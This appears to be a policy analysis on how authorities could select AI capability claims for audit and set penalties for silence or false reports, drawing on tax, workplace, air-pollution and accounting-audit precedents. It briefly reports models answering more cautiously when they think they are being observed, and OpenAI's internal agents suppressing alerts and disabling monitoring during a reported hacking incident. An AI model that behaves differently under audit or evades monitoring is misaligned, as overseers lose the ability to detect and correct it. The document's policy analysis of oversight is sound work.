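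In the last row, using the score is worse than having no score. This could happen if a developer learned how the score worked and took more care over claims likely to score highly. The auditor would get little warning, because all 50 high-risk claims would pass and the industry would look honest.

Risk-based tests also give a distorted picture of the industry. If the auditor finds one false claim among the 60 tested and multiplies by ten, the estimate is ten false claims among the 600, when there are really three. A careful auditor would count each high-risk claim tested as two claims and each low-risk one as 50. This works on average because the auditor chose randomly within each group, but the estimate is very unstable because one false claim among the ten low-risk tests would add 50 to it.

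Random selection does three things that a risk score can't. It shows how common violations are, including where nobody suspected them. It keeps parties with low scores uncertain about whether they will be audited. It also provides evidence for correcting the score, because an agency that updates its score using only violations found in audits chosen by the score will keep auditing the same kinds of parties.

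### How the IRS chooses tax returns

The US tax agency, the IRS, selects some returns for audit by computer screening and others by random sampling, according to its *Compliance presence*. The *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* gives audit rates for tax year 2021, the latest year for which the usual time limit on audits has passed.

| Type of return | Share audited |
|---|---|
| All individuals | 0.3% |
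| Individuals with income under $25,000 | 0.5% |
| Individuals with $100,000 to $200,000 | 0.2% |
| Individuals with $1 million to $5 million | 0.9% |
| Individuals with $5 million to $10 million | 3.9% |
| Individuals with $10 million or more | 6.6% |
| All corporations | 0.4% |
| Corporations with assets of $1 billion to $5 billion | 5.7% |
| Corporations with assets of $20 billion or more | 35.9% |

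(The second row leaves out people who reported no positive income.) Even among the largest corporations, nearly two-thirds of returns were not audited. The IRS can tolerate such low overall audit rates partly because of third-party reporting, which has no equivalent for a model's capabilities.

The rates also combine very different kinds of audit. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in the 2025 fiscal year, 81% of them by post. A letter asking someone to prove that they qualify for a tax credit counts as one audit, and so does a long examination of a multinational company. Audit rates for AI developers would have the same problem if a three-week test and a year-long examination inside the company each counted as one audit.

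Audit coverage can also fall quickly. The IRS started about 387,000 audits of individuals in fiscal year 2024 and 307,000 in 2025, according to data from the agency's inspector general cited by the tax news site Taxgirl (2026). (The site gives the fall as 30%, but these counts imply 21%.) For people with incomes above $400,000, the number fell from about 58,000 to 43,000.

The IRS relies heavily on the DIF score, a secret formula that estimates how likely an audit is to change the tax due, to choose ordinary audits. It calibrates its scoring with the National Research Program, which thoroughly audits several thousand returns drawn at random. The agency also uses these random audits to estimate misreporting. Ordinary audits would give too high a figure, because the agency chose most of those returns for looking wrong.

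A score can also be accurate but predict the wrong thing. Among closed audits for tax year 2021, 43% of those in the top income group ended with no change to the tax, compared with 13% for individuals overall. A tax agency that wanted as few fruitless audits as possible would therefore avoid the rich, even though the average audit in the top group led to about $175,000 in recommended extra tax, compared with $14,000 overall.

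This choice of target can have serious side effects. In 2023, Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS doesn't record race. Much of the difference came from audits of people claiming a credit for low earners. They found that the disparity would not have arisen if the IRS had chosen those audits to recover the most unpaid tax. Similarly, a score for AI developers that predicted any error in a system card would direct auditors to wrong token limits when they should be checking claims about biological weapons.

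### Workplace inspections

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for far more workplaces than it can inspect. Under one programme, it allocated some inspections at random, which let researchers compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that were not inspected. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

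They then used machine learning to estimate what OSHA could have achieved by choosing differently. The best rule was to inspect the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. It would have averted up to twice as many injuries, or nearly five per inspection. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done almost as well.

These two rules can conflict, because a dangerous workplace may be one where an inspector can't change much. For AI, the first rule would favour auditing a claim about a model before release, when the developer can still add safeguards, over an equally doubtful claim about a model it is about to retire. The gains in the study come from applying the rules to past data, so OSHA might achieve less if employers learned how it chose workplaces to inspect and adapted.

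OSHA's records illustrate the danger of using self-reported data to choose whom to inspect. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, an older post from the Center for Progressive Reform, warned that choosing by injury rate alone led the agency to inspect many firms that were fully compliant and miss others whose rates were low because they had reported inaccurately. An AI authority that targeted developers reporting high capability scores would make the same mistake, because a developer that ran poor tests or lied would get fewer audits.

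### Air pollution on unmonitored days

An audit of the right places can still fail if people know when the inspector will come. Many American air monitors measured fine particles on only one day in six, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency published before each year began. The agency preferred a fixed cycle because it gave reasonably representative readings and was easier to administer than a random one.

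Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution around these monitors on monitored days and on the other five days. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a small difference that is about the same as the usual one between weekdays and weekends. The difference was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good.

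Weather is a poor explanation because it doesn't follow a six-day calendar. The pattern didn't appear around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared when a monitor that ran one day in six closed. Local governments may have contributed to it. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10% more likely on days when the monitors were running to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less.

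Monitoring less often saved a modest amount. The agency estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 if it ran daily. Across about 600 sites, the difference was roughly $12 million a year.

An AI developer usually knows even more than these counties did, since it arranges the evaluators' access and agrees the dates. It could put its best safety staff on the audited model, or delay a risky internal experiment until the auditors had gone. The model itself may also behave differently depending on whom it thinks it is talking to. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found this in frontier models in August 2026. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI company employees.

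Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that having people review random samples of a model's conversations won't reveal new problems before they happen. Steinhardt is right about dangerous capabilities, which may never appear in ordinary use. Random samples of real use could show whether the model behaves as it did in the tests, but auditors would still have to test for capabilities that might appear only if someone deliberately tried to elicit them.

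### How the accounting board inspects auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which checks the auditors of American listed companies, is the closest match to what AI would need. A few firms dominate auditing, as they do AI. The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the stock market's value. The board inspects every firm with more than 100 listed clients each year, and smaller ones at least every three years. In 2024, the firms inspected under the yearly requirement were the six largest and, according to the PCAOB, eight others.

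The PCAOB therefore inspects every large firm, but only some of each firm's work. In 2025, it reviewed 64 of Deloitte's audits, according to its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026). It chose 48 by risk and 12 at random. A team studying particular themes, such as work that firms had sent to offshore centres, chose the other four. The inspectors read only part of each audit, usually the most complex or error-prone part.

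The companion reports *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* and *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* give the same split. The board counts an audit as deficient if the firm did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. The company's accounts may still be correct. Inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's files but have no direct access to the company's books or managers.

Combining the three firms' figures shows how much the risk-based choices helped.

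| How the board chose the audits | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By risk | 28 of 128 (22%) | 16 of 144 (11%) |
| At random or by the themes team | 9 of 43 (21%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |

In 2023, audits chosen by risk were deficient at almost the same rate as those chosen by other methods. In 2025, they were deficient about five times as often as the others. The board may have become better at judging risk, but the numbers in the second row are small enough for chance to explain much of the change. Too few audits were randomly selected at any one firm to estimate its deficiency rate precisely. None of Deloitte's 12 randomly selected audits was deficient in 2025, which is compatible with a true deficiency rate of up to 22%.

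*Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives overall rates for 2025 of 5% each for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers, 13% for KPMG, 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO. In the previous year's inspections, the board found problems in about half of the audits it reviewed at eight mid-sized firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

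The combined rate for the Big Four fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, and it isn't clear why. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates the odds of the latest fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%. The post suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient, since the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises it, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget.

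The post describes this as speculation, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. The calculation of the odds also treats the two years as comparable, although the board warns that its mix of audits changes from year to year. Audits may have improved, or inspectors may have become more lenient. The board's coverage figures can't show which, because it reviewed almost the same number of audits in both years.

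An AI authority could run into the same problem if its auditors reported fewer false claims each year. It could address this with random back-checks, as in Gujarat, judged by a standard that stayed the same from year to year. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw accreditation. This body would need random back-checks and some protection from political pressure over its findings.

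### What could go into a risk score for AI

An authority could build a risk score from information that it already receives or could easily request. Each likely ingredient has a weakness.

| Feature | Why it might raise the risk | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A test score just below the developer's cutoff | Slightly better elicitation could take the model over the line | The developer sets the cutoff and may have stopped testing early |
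| A large rise in training compute or in outside test scores | The model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked | A distilled model can improve a lot with little compute of its own |
| Little time between the end of training and release | The testers had less time for elicitation | A well-prepared team can test quickly |
| Missing details in the system card | The reader can't rule out a weak test | A careful company may write short documents |
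| Past corrections and incidents | The company's checks may be poor | Companies that admit mistakes would get more audits |
| Very wide use, or heavy use inside the company | A false claim could do more damage | This measures cost, not the chance that the claim is false |

The fifth feature needs particular caution because Anthropic corrected two statements in its system cards, and a simple score would rank it higher for auditing than a company that had made the same mistakes and kept quiet. Giving self-reported errors much less weight would reduce this problem.

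There are also far too few known false claims to calculate the weights statistically, as the IRS can. A common rule of thumb calls for about ten known violations for each feature in such a model, so six features would need about 60 false claims. In the worked example, 60 random tests a year would find 0.3 false claims on average, so finding 60 false claims would take 200 years. Even if every claim were tested, it would take 20 years to find that many, and the AI models would have changed completely by then.

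The actual rate of false claims may be higher than three in 600, which would shorten the wait. But the first of the state laws took effect only in January 2026, and people still dispute whether some of the best-known cases, such as the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, involved a violation. For now, a risk score for AI would be a set of expert guesses expressed as numbers. It could still be useful, but the authority should reserve a good share of its tests for random selection until it knows whether the guesses are right.

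### Models that change between audits

In the example, each developer releases a model about every 13 weeks. Suppose an auditor starts work on the day of a release and takes six weeks. The findings then describe the developer's newest model for about seven weeks, and for the rest of the year its customers use models the auditor never examined. The yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028 could easily have this problem if it focused on one model.

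Developers also change models after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings could become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest in-depth, periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. New releases and serious incidents would trigger a shorter review, and automated tests would run continuously to detect changes in the product's behaviour.

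This would be a sensible way to spend limited effort, but someone has to decide which releases trigger a review. If the developer decides, it could call a much stronger model a minor update. An authority would do better to use signs it can check independently, such as the amount of computing used since the last review or a jump in scores on outside tests. It could also review a few supposedly minor updates at random, just as the IRS audits some tax returns that look ordinary.

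### Who could do the work

Suppose that testing one claim properly takes two specialists three weeks. Testing 60 claims would then take 360 person-weeks, or about eight full-time staff for a year, and testing all 600 would take about 80 staff. The whole field has perhaps a few hundred evaluators, so testing 60 claims is realistic, but testing all 600 would occupy a large share of them.

The public bodies that might do this work differ greatly in resources. The available figures come from different years and count different kinds of staff, so they allow only a rough comparison.

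| Body | Staff | Money | Role in testing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work | About €9 million offered in 2025 for outside help with safety evaluations | Can demand access by law |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year | Tests by voluntary agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Far fewer than the UK institute | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under its earlier name | Tests by voluntary agreement |
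| California Office of Emergency Services | More than 1,000, mostly for fires, earthquakes and other disasters | No separate public figure for its AI work appears to exist | Receives reports but can't demand tests under SB 53 |
| METR and Apollo Research | 21 to 50, and about 15 to 20 | Largely donations and contracts | Test when developers give them access |

The PCAOB had a budget of about $400 million in 2025, and it still reviews only parts of the audits it samples. An AI authority would need less money, because the PCAOB covers thousands of listed companies, far more than there are frontier AI developers. But the PCAOB can recruit from a profession with agreed standards. Krywko reports that AI has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit and too few people qualified to do one.

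The shortage may be worse than a headcount suggests, because eight people with the wrong mix of skills would not get through the 60 tests. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. This may be too strict for a narrow test, since a biologist and an engineer could check a claim about laboratory protocols without an expert in chip design. It is more convincing for an audit of the whole company.

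Political decisions can also remove capacity suddenly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) that officials had fired the American centre's new head within days of hiring him. He also wrote that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of that spring's alarm over new models. An authority that planned to rely on the centre's tests would have needed an alternative. Ball was criticising the government's handling of AI, and the centre's position may have changed since.

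A shortage of people is a bigger obstacle than money. Based on Brundage and colleagues' estimates, basic AAL-1 audits of all 20 models in the example would cost $6 million to $12 million a year, which five large developers could easily afford between them.

An authority with enough staff for only 60 tests could start with two claims from each of the 20 system cards, choosing those about the most dangerous capabilities, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. That would take 40 tests. It could draw the other 20 at random from the remaining 560 claims, giving each a chance of about 3.6%. Every developer and every model would then face some testing, but only 10% of claims would be tested. To keep readers from reading too much into the full coverage of developers and models, the authority could publish those two figures together with the 10% figure and the number of tests it chose at random.

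## Penalties for silence and for false statements

Catching false claims changes developers' behavior only if developers lose something by making them. The disclosure laws set fines for this purpose, but a fine can also give a developer a reason to hide a problem, depending on how the fine compares with what the developer would lose by telling the truth.

### Silence, falsehood and weak safeguards

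A developer can break a disclosure law by filing nothing or by filing a false report. Either violation may leave a safety problem undisclosed, such as a model with weak safeguards against biological misuse.

Suppose a law fined developers $100 million for weak safeguards and $1 million for filing no report. A developer that found its safeguards were weak would save $99 million by not filing, even if the authority was certain to fine it for not filing. To prevent this, the fine for not filing has to cost the developer at least as much as an honest report would.

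US law requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency immediately if they learn that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 1981, the chemical company DuPont had evidence that PFOA, which it used to make Teflon, could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby. DuPont did not report this, and the agency learned of it in 2001 from a lawyer who was suing the company. In 2005, DuPont settled the agency's case over its failure to report for $16.5 million, about 0.06% of that year's sales. In 2017, DuPont and a company it had spun off agreed to pay about $671 million, roughly 40 times as much, to people who said PFOA had made them ill.

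The three state AI laws set the same maximum fine for a missing report, a false statement and a breach of the developer's own framework, so a developer cannot lower its maximum fine by staying silent instead of lying. Having a dangerous capability is not an offence in itself. But an honest report can still harm the developer, because the framework may require safeguards that delay a release, and lawyers can quote the report in court.

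### The maximum penalties

The California amounts come from the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York amounts from the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) and *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), and the Illinois amounts from the Act published by the Illinois General Assembly. The European figures come from Mondaq. The last two rows show older American laws that require companies or households to answer government questions.

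| Law | No report | False report | Weak safeguards | Imposed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | The same | The same, if the developer broke its own framework | Never, as far as is publicly known |
| New York, RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | The same; $1,000 a day for uncorrected errors in the disclosure statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the developer broke its own framework | Never; takes effect in January 2027 |
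| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York; also covers a missing audit | As in New York | As in New York | Never; takes effect in January 2027, in part 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | The same, if the provider broke its duty to reduce systemic risk | Never, as far as is publicly known |
| Defense Production Act surveys | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison for wilful refusal | Up to five years in prison under the general law on false statements | Not covered | No prosecution over a survey is publicly known |
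| Census Bureau surveys | Up to $100 for a household, $500 for a business | Up to $500 for a household, $10,000 for a business | Not covered | A handful of prosecutions, the last after the 1970 census |

(A general sentencing law lets American courts exceed some of the older dollar limits in the last two rows.)

SB 53 and SB 315 prohibit all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers can be fined. A developer with $400 million in revenue could therefore lie in its transparency report without risking a fine under either law, although general consumer law might still apply.

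Illinois also set a penalty of at most $1 million for the first yearly audit a developer skips, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit would cost. A developer would save little or nothing by skipping one, and the limit rises to $3 million the next year. But a developer that expected a bad result could delay it for a year quite cheaply.

Legislators reduced the penalties before passing the final versions. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's limits were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts.

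Under EU law, a company also has a limited right to stay silent. Under a 1989 judgment in a competition case about the chemical company Orkem, the European Commission can demand facts and documents but can't force a company to admit that it broke the law. If courts apply this to the AI Act, a developer would have to hand over its test logs but might be allowed to refuse to say whether it had violated Article 55.

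### When a fine is large enough

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people weigh the gain from an offence against the expected punishment. If *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the fine and *G* the gain, a fine deters when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*, so the fine must exceed *G*/*p*. Becker also pointed out that raising a fine costs society almost nothing, while raising the chance of detection requires more inspectors. A government that wants cheap deterrence will therefore prefer large fines and few inspections.

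If a developer with $40 billion in turnover made all three false claims in the earlier example, 60 random tests would have a 27% chance of catching at least one. A $1 million fine would then have an expected cost of $270,000 (0.27 × $1 million), while a fine of 3% of turnover, or $1.2 billion, would have an expected cost of $324 million.

If the false claims let the developer release its model four weeks earlier, without adding safeguards first, and each week is worth $50 million in profit, the developer gains $200 million. A fine would have to exceed $200 million ÷ 0.27, or about $741 million, to deter it. The European maximum is high enough, but the Californian maximum would be too low even if detection were certain.

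Counting violations separately helps only a little. If one discovery led all three states to impose the maximum for each false claim, the developer would owe $3 million in California and $7 million each in New York and Illinois. The total would be $17 million, with an expected cost of about $4.6 million.

However, the Commission rarely imposes the maximum. In 2014, during the Commission's review of its purchase of WhatsApp, Facebook said it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced plans to link them. The Commission concluded that matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In 2017 it fined the company €110 million, about 0.4% of turnover, though the legal maximum was 1%. The case is a close precedent for AI disclosures because Facebook made a false statement about a technical capability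 to a regulator that couldn't easily test it.

The table shows what each choice would cost the developer in the example. It assumes that the authority always notices a missing report.

| Choice | California's maximum | EU maximum | EU fine of 0.4% of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly and delay the release | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| File nothing | $1 million | $1,200 million | $160 million |
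| File a false report | $0.27 million | $324 million | $43 million |

Honesty is the cheapest choice only in the middle column. In the other two, lying is cheaper than silence because the authority notices a missing report far more easily than a false one. All four AI laws set equal fines for the two offences, so they still give developers more reason to lie than to stay silent.

The $200 million is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If the early release were worth $20 million, even a European fine of 0.4% would make honesty the cheapest choice. A $1 million fine would be too small for any plausible gain to a company of this size.

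### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats a false statement as a deliberate choice, but many false capability claims will be honest mistakes. A fine can still lead a developer to test more carefully if it covers negligence, as the EU's does. The state laws have a good-faith exemption, so an attorney general has to prove the statement false and also win an argument about what the developer believed. If the Commission faced a similar difficulty and won only half its cases, the expected cost of the maximum European fine would fall from $324 million to $162 million, which is less than the gain.

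Damage to a developer's reputation could add a lot to a small fine. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found in 2008 that American companies caught falsifying their accounts lost over seven times as much from damage to their reputations as from legal penalties. But a 2005 study by Karpoff and other colleagues found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much share value as they paid in legal penalties, so reputation added little. This is probably because false accounts hurt a company's own investors, while pollution mostly hurts strangers. A false claim about a model's ability to help make biological weapons would also mostly endanger strangers, although a false claim about an AI agent's reliability would worry paying customers.

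Losing access to a market could cost more than a fine. In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the market as an interim measure, even before opening proceedings, if an infringement appears likely and there is a risk of serious damage. If Europe provided a fifth of the $50 million a week, 20 weeks without European sales would cancel the developer's gain. The three state laws contain no such power, though a court might order something similar under other laws.

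The AI laws in the table also fine companies rather than the people who make the decisions. An executive whose bonus depends on an early launch may not care much about a fine that shareholders pay, but a prison sentence falls on the executive personally. Oliver Schmidt, a Volkswagen manager who helped mislead American regulators about diesel emissions, received a seven-year sentence in 2017. Personal liability could backfire, though, if executives protected themselves by asking not to see bad test results.

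Becker's model also doesn't easily explain why people answer the census. Many more households reply when the law requires it, although the government hasn't prosecuted anyone for half a century. In the last known case, an appeal court overturned a Hawaiian man's $50 fine because the government had prosecuted only people who publicly opposed the census. People seem to obey partly because they think they should, and some AI developers may too. But honesty might cost a developer $200 million, whereas the census takes a household only an hour.

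### Lighter treatment for developers who report themselves

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued that offenders who confess should pay slightly less than the expected fine for those who stay quiet. In the example, a developer that hides its false claims faces an expected cost of $324 million. If the authority charged $320 million to a developer that came forward, the developer would save money by confessing. Making false claims would still be almost as expensive, so deterrence would hardly change. The authority would save the cost of an investigation, and users would get the safeguards sooner.

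The discount needed to encourage confession depends on the chance of detection. If that chance is 10%, hiding has an expected cost of $120 million, so a developer would confess only if the reduced fine were lower than that. But then it could release the model early, gain $200 million, confess and still come out ahead, so leniency can't make up for weak detection.

An Environmental Protection Agency policy addresses part of this problem. A company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and promptly fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency may still recover any profit from the violation. In the AI example, the authority would collect the $200 million gain but waive the rest of the fine. The policy excludes violations found through monitoring that the law already requires. If an AI authority copied it word for word, violations found through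 many capability tests would not qualify.

This probably would not reveal much. Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico found in 2004 that most of the violations companies reported under the agency's policy were minor, often involving paperwork. An AI developer might likewise admit to a minor error, such as a wrong token limit, but not disclose something more serious, such as a biology test.

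None of the three state laws sets a lower fine for developers who report their own violations. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, so an attorney general could ask for less, but a developer deciding whether to report a violation can't rely on that.

### Checking past violators more often

In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the environmental economist Winston Harrington showed that when legislators won't let a regulator impose large fines, it can get more compliance from the same number of inspections by concentrating them on firms it has already caught breaking the rules.

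Suppose thorough testing costs a developer $1 million a year and the largest possible fine is also $1 million. If each developer has a one-in-six chance of being inspected each year, the expected fine for not testing is at most about $167,000, so a developer that cares only about money will not test.

The authority could instead keep two lists. It inspects developers on the ordinary list with a 10% chance each year, and moves violators it catches to a watch list without fining them. It inspects developers on the watch list with a 50% chance each year, fines violators $1 million, and moves those that pass back to the ordinary list. A developer that keeps violating on the watch list pays an average of $500,000 a year in fines. A developer that complies while on the watch list spends $1 million a year on tests for an average of two years, then skips the tests for about ten years on the ordinary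 list. It spends $2 million every 12 years, or about $167,000 a year, so complying on the watch list is cheaper.

Under either system, the authority inspects each developer twice every 12 years on average. With the two lists, it gets two years of proper testing in every 12 instead of none. This is still not much. With these numbers, the two lists work only for duties that cost up to $3 million a year, and they wouldn't stop the $200 million early launch.

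Some evidence suggests that escalation helps in practice. In 2020, Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer modelled American air-pollution enforcement, in which repeat offenders face closer scrutiny and higher fines. They estimated that pollution damage would rise by 164% if regulators treated all offenders alike while collecting the same amount in fines.

New York and Illinois allow larger fines for repeat violations, but their laws give no authority the power to inspect a model. The European Commission could use Harrington's method through its power to evaluate models. It would have to leave self-reporting developers off the watch list, or at least give them a quick way off it, because closer scrutiny would otherwise cancel the benefit of leniency.

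### Enforcement up to December 2026

Most public enforcement has concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which another company detected. None of it has yet led to a known fine for a missing or false capability report.

On 3 August, attorneys general from 15 states wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked the company to preserve documents and stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks, and demanded that it protect whistleblowers. California, New York and Illinois, the states with disclosure laws, did not sign. The letter imposed no penalty, but the attorneys general warned that destroying evidence could lead to sanctions if the states later sued.

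An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement unless the statement also breaks a specific rule or an earlier order, so the inquiry may lead to promises about future conduct before any fine.

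*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a new accusation from the Midas Project that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. If the group is right, this is a case of silence under California's SB 53, which is easier to prove than a false score. No penalty is publicly known.

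The state's main action concerns the attack itself. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) records a formal investigation announced in August and a subpoena served on 29 September. The state sued on 16 November. The caption of the Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of developing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public about this.

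SB 53 may be a poor fit for the attack because it defines reportable incidents narrowly. The older law could also bring larger penalties. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. If a court counted only the "80 known incidents" that Attorney General Rob Bonta mentions in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the total would be $200,000. But courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading material about pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

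California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Giving them up would remove the gain from Becker's calculation, which a fixed fine can't do. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

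Some of those publications now help the state's case. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's statement in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers for a rival developer could reasonably advise it to publish less. But Bonta also complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations, so silence would not necessarily have protected the company.

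The European Commission has asked questions but has not announced a fine. This is unsurprising, because it must first send the company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and it normally has five years from the conduct to act. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years.

### Whether penalties discourage testing

A developer can't report or lie about a result it doesn't have. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a serious biology test would reveal a capability requiring the $200 million delay. Running the test then has an expected cost of $40 million, plus the cost of the test itself. A developer that skips the test can truthfully write that it has seen no evidence of the capability.

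*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), by the legal economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, analyses how a duty to disclose affects testing. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can test freely because it can keep bad results to itself. A duty to disclose removes that option, so the company may test less. In the paper's model, the resulting loss of information can outweigh the benefit of disclosure.

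The objection is stronger for capabilities that developers have less commercial reason to measure. Developers want to know how well a model writes and attacks software because customers pay for closely related skills, but hardly anyone pays for help with a pathogen. Developers also have reasons to test that are unrelated to fines, including fear of causing a disaster, and many ran such tests before any law required a report.

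The attorneys general's letter directly pressured OpenAI to stop testing its models for advanced hacking until it showed that it could run the tests safely. The attorneys general had a good reason, because the tests had led to a real attack. But developers also use these tests to find out whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. A request for secure testing facilities, with a deadline, would have dealt with the danger without asking the company to stop testing.

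The usual answer is a duty to test. American chemical law required companies to report substantial risks they knew about, but usually didn't require them to test chemicals already on sale. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the Environmental Protection Agency had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. Companies may have skipped tests mainly to save money, so the figure doesn't show how much they feared bad results. In 2016, Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests.

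The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models. The three state laws only require a large developer to follow its own framework, so a developer can limit the tests it must run by promising few of them.

A duty to test is easier to enforce than a duty to get the right answer, because an auditor can check the logs to see whether a test was run. In the example, the fine for skipping the test would need to exceed $40 million even if the authority always noticed, which is far above any state maximum. A developer could still test with little effort and find nothing, so the law would need to set a minimum level of elicitation effort. Tests by the authority would also make ignorance less valuable to the developer, provided that the law treated a failure to look as negligence rather than good faith.
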